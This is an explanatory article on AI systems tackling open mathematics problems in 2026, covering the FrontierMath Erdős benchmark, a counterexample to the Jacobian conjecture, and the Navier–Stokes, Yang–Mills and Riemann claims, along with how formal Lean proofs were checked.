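The second round had ten new problems and proper controls. The organisers ran four systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses* (programs that call a public model repeatedly and manage its work) from teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA and Princeton. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who or what had written them. They judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions, as journal referees do.

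Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. A problem counts if any of the four systems solved it, so the total can be higher than any one system's score. The problems also had short proofs, which their contributors had already found. Still, those proofs were unpublished, so a model can't have copied them, and expert referees are much harder to satisfy than a program that checks a final number.

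### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) frames the question of what AI can do as a conjecture with gaps to fill in: some tools will, at some expense and with some supervision, accomplish some research tasks. Almost any success would confirm that, so the disagreement is about the amounts. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint in a lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the failures, we can't calculate a success rate. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on conjectures drawn at random.

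Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, took another approach in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he thought were difficult and important enough for a solution to merit a paper in a leading journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in *Lean*, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

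Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It worked without human guidance or internet access, but it could use Lean, a computer algebra system, Python and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

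Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. Over all attempts it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

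The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra succeeded every time on two problems, while 172 attempts at 56 others produced no solutions. If Astra had a 3% chance at every problem, the probability of six successes in six attempts would be about one in a billion, so luck can't explain this difference. Astra evidently had methods that reliably solved a few of the problems, and at this budget none that worked on most of the rest.

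The scores may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that the Lean library didn't contain yet.

### What Astra found

Erdős called Problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem". The goal is to choose *n* positive whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum and the largest number, N, is as small as possible.

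The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, with N = 8. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose 16 selections have the sums 0, 3, 5 to 16, 18 and 21. Here N is 7, or about 0.44 × 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that N can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's reached a fraction of about 0.22. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like for large enough *n*. It built the sets from a sequence of matrices (square tables of numbers) whose determinants shrink towards zero. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of *lattices* (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

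Problem 74 concerns networks of points joined by lines. A network is *bipartite* if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some networks would need infinitely many colours even if every finite part could be made bipartite by removing very few lines. Astra proved that if the number of lines to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the part, three colours are always enough. The proof removes a few lines at a time until two colours are enough, then puts the lines back in stages while controlling where the third colour appears.

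No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known when Epoch made the list, so Astra can't have repeated one from its training text. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that its six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, which would be hard to explain if Astra were retrieving a stored answer.

### A counterexample you can check by hand

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the *Jacobian conjecture*. The conjecture is about whether you can always undo certain functions built from *polynomials* (sums of powers such as 3x² + 2x).

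With one variable, elementary calculus gives the answer. If a polynomial's derivative is a nonzero constant, its graph is a sloping straight line, and another polynomial can undo it. With several variables, the *Jacobian determinant* replaces the derivative. If it is a nonzero constant, the function doesn't flatten or fold space around any point. The conjecture is that a second polynomial function must then return every point to where it started, as SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains. Ott-Heinrich Keller stated it for any number of dimensions in 1939, and several well-known mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain errors.

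Claude's function, which NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* reproduces, turns three numbers x, y and z into

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the three outputs are

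−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

A map that sends three points to the same point has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. The two-dimensional version is still open.

NDTV reports that Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman confirmed the counterexample, but anyone can check it without relying on them or on Anthropic. It is harder to tell from the formula how the model found it. Alpöge supplied the problem after a friend had asked about it. A counterexample of this kind is hard to find but quick to check, so the model could try many candidates. Such a search might depend on a new idea about these functions or on a good choice of familiar forms.

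### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI made the largest claim of the year on 8 September, about the *Navier–Stokes equations*, which describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. A much simpler equation illustrates such a breakdown. If a speed *v* starts at 1 and always grows at the rate v², then its value at time *t* is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

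OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen in a fluid. In its solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its core spins faster as it shrinks. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) adds that a smooth outside force drives the fluid, a version of the problem that the Clay Institute allows. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important yet by an AI model, provided it held up.

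The result relied heavily on search. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked for about 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

It is harder to say how much came from other people. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of their work before its release. But The Pioneer reports that the company can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI also began only after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Those rumours were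 a hint that a solution was within reach, which the mathematicians who had worked on the problem for decades couldn't be sure of.

### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

A proof that Lean accepts is valid, barring bugs in Lean, but people still have to confirm that the statement it proves is the problem they care about. A paper that comes with the Lean code may also give a different argument from the one Lean checked.

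This happened with Navier–Stokes. The Lean code compiled, and NPR found a consensus among mathematicians that the result was correct. But in early September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had fully verified the 166-page paper (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So there is good reason to believe the theorem, but less to trust the paper's explanation of it.

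Also on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides a partial outside measure, using a list of 68 problems that Bloom fixed in advance. By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of them, many through this release, which is far more than the five that Astra had solved. But Epoch's budget didn't apply to OpenAI's own work, so the two numbers don't compare the models under equal conditions.

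On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that *Yang–Mills theory*, physicists' framework for forces between particles, is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem and don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

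On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the *Riemann hypothesis*, the best-known open question about prime numbers. He says he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps that he can't yet fully explain. Press reports differ on how far the proof has been checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. Three days later, the same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement is the real hypothesis. Both reports could be true if the specialists checked only the code. Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed to have shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force, but they hadn't yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

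### Text, rewards, search, tools and people

We can't separate the contributions of text and rewards in any of these results. The models learned the definitions, theorems and standard methods of mathematics largely from text, and rewards probably made them better at carrying out long arguments, but both kinds of training changed the same weights. A checker like Lean may also have helped both during training and during the search.

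The contributions from outside the model are easier to list.

| Result | Search and tools | People | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round | Four systems, three of them harnesses | Mathematicians supplied problems they had solved | Expert referees |
| Two Erdős problems, official run | One attempt each, with Lean, algebra software and old papers | Bloom chose the problems | Lean check run by Epoch |
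| Jacobian counterexample | Claude Fable 5 | Alpöge posed the problem | Tao and Lichtman, and anyone with a pencil |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Up to 10,000 agents, and Lean | OpenAI chose the problem after rumours of a solution | Mathematicians compiled the code, and Hansen's team compared it with the paper |
| Yang–Mills existence | An OpenAI model, and Lean | Tadeusz Balaban developed the underlying techniques in the 1980s | Five physicists checked the formal statement |
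| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, and Lean | Alpöge chose the approach | Conflicting reports |

### New concepts or known methods

Most mathematicians who have commented are cautious about how new the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Bloom used to object to measuring AI progress by Erdős problems, because many that models had solved were obscure and needed only simple variations on well-known methods. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including the problem about distances between points, and calls their solution a watershed.

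The Yang–Mills proof looks more like the completion of a known programme. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's plan had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no such groundwork for the second half of the problem, and guesses that it is "pretty far off". This fits Gangloff's view that models are good at searching with existing concepts and poor at inventing new ones. However, a proof can build on earlier work and still be original, as Newton's work did when it built on Wallis's.

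Hardly anyone can tell whether the Navier–Stokes proof contains an important new concept. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained to NPR that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford said that the aim had always been to gain the human understanding behind the answer. These complaints aren't evidence that the model merely recombined what it had read, because a proof that nobody can follow might still contain an important new concept.

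All these problems also came with a precise statement, so they required what Zahavy calls deduction, not new axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. A long proof needs lemmas, so a model that completes such a proof without help has found at least some useful statements. But Newton had to come up with the statement that connects areas and slopes himself.

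Mathematicians could recognise calculus as a new method because it worked on curves unrelated to the ones Newton and Leibniz began with. Once somebody has rewritten the new proofs clearly enough, mathematicians can check whether they also contain new methods by trying the ideas on other problems. Bloom's version of Astra's first proof, which uses lattices instead of matrices, is an early attempt at such a rewrite.
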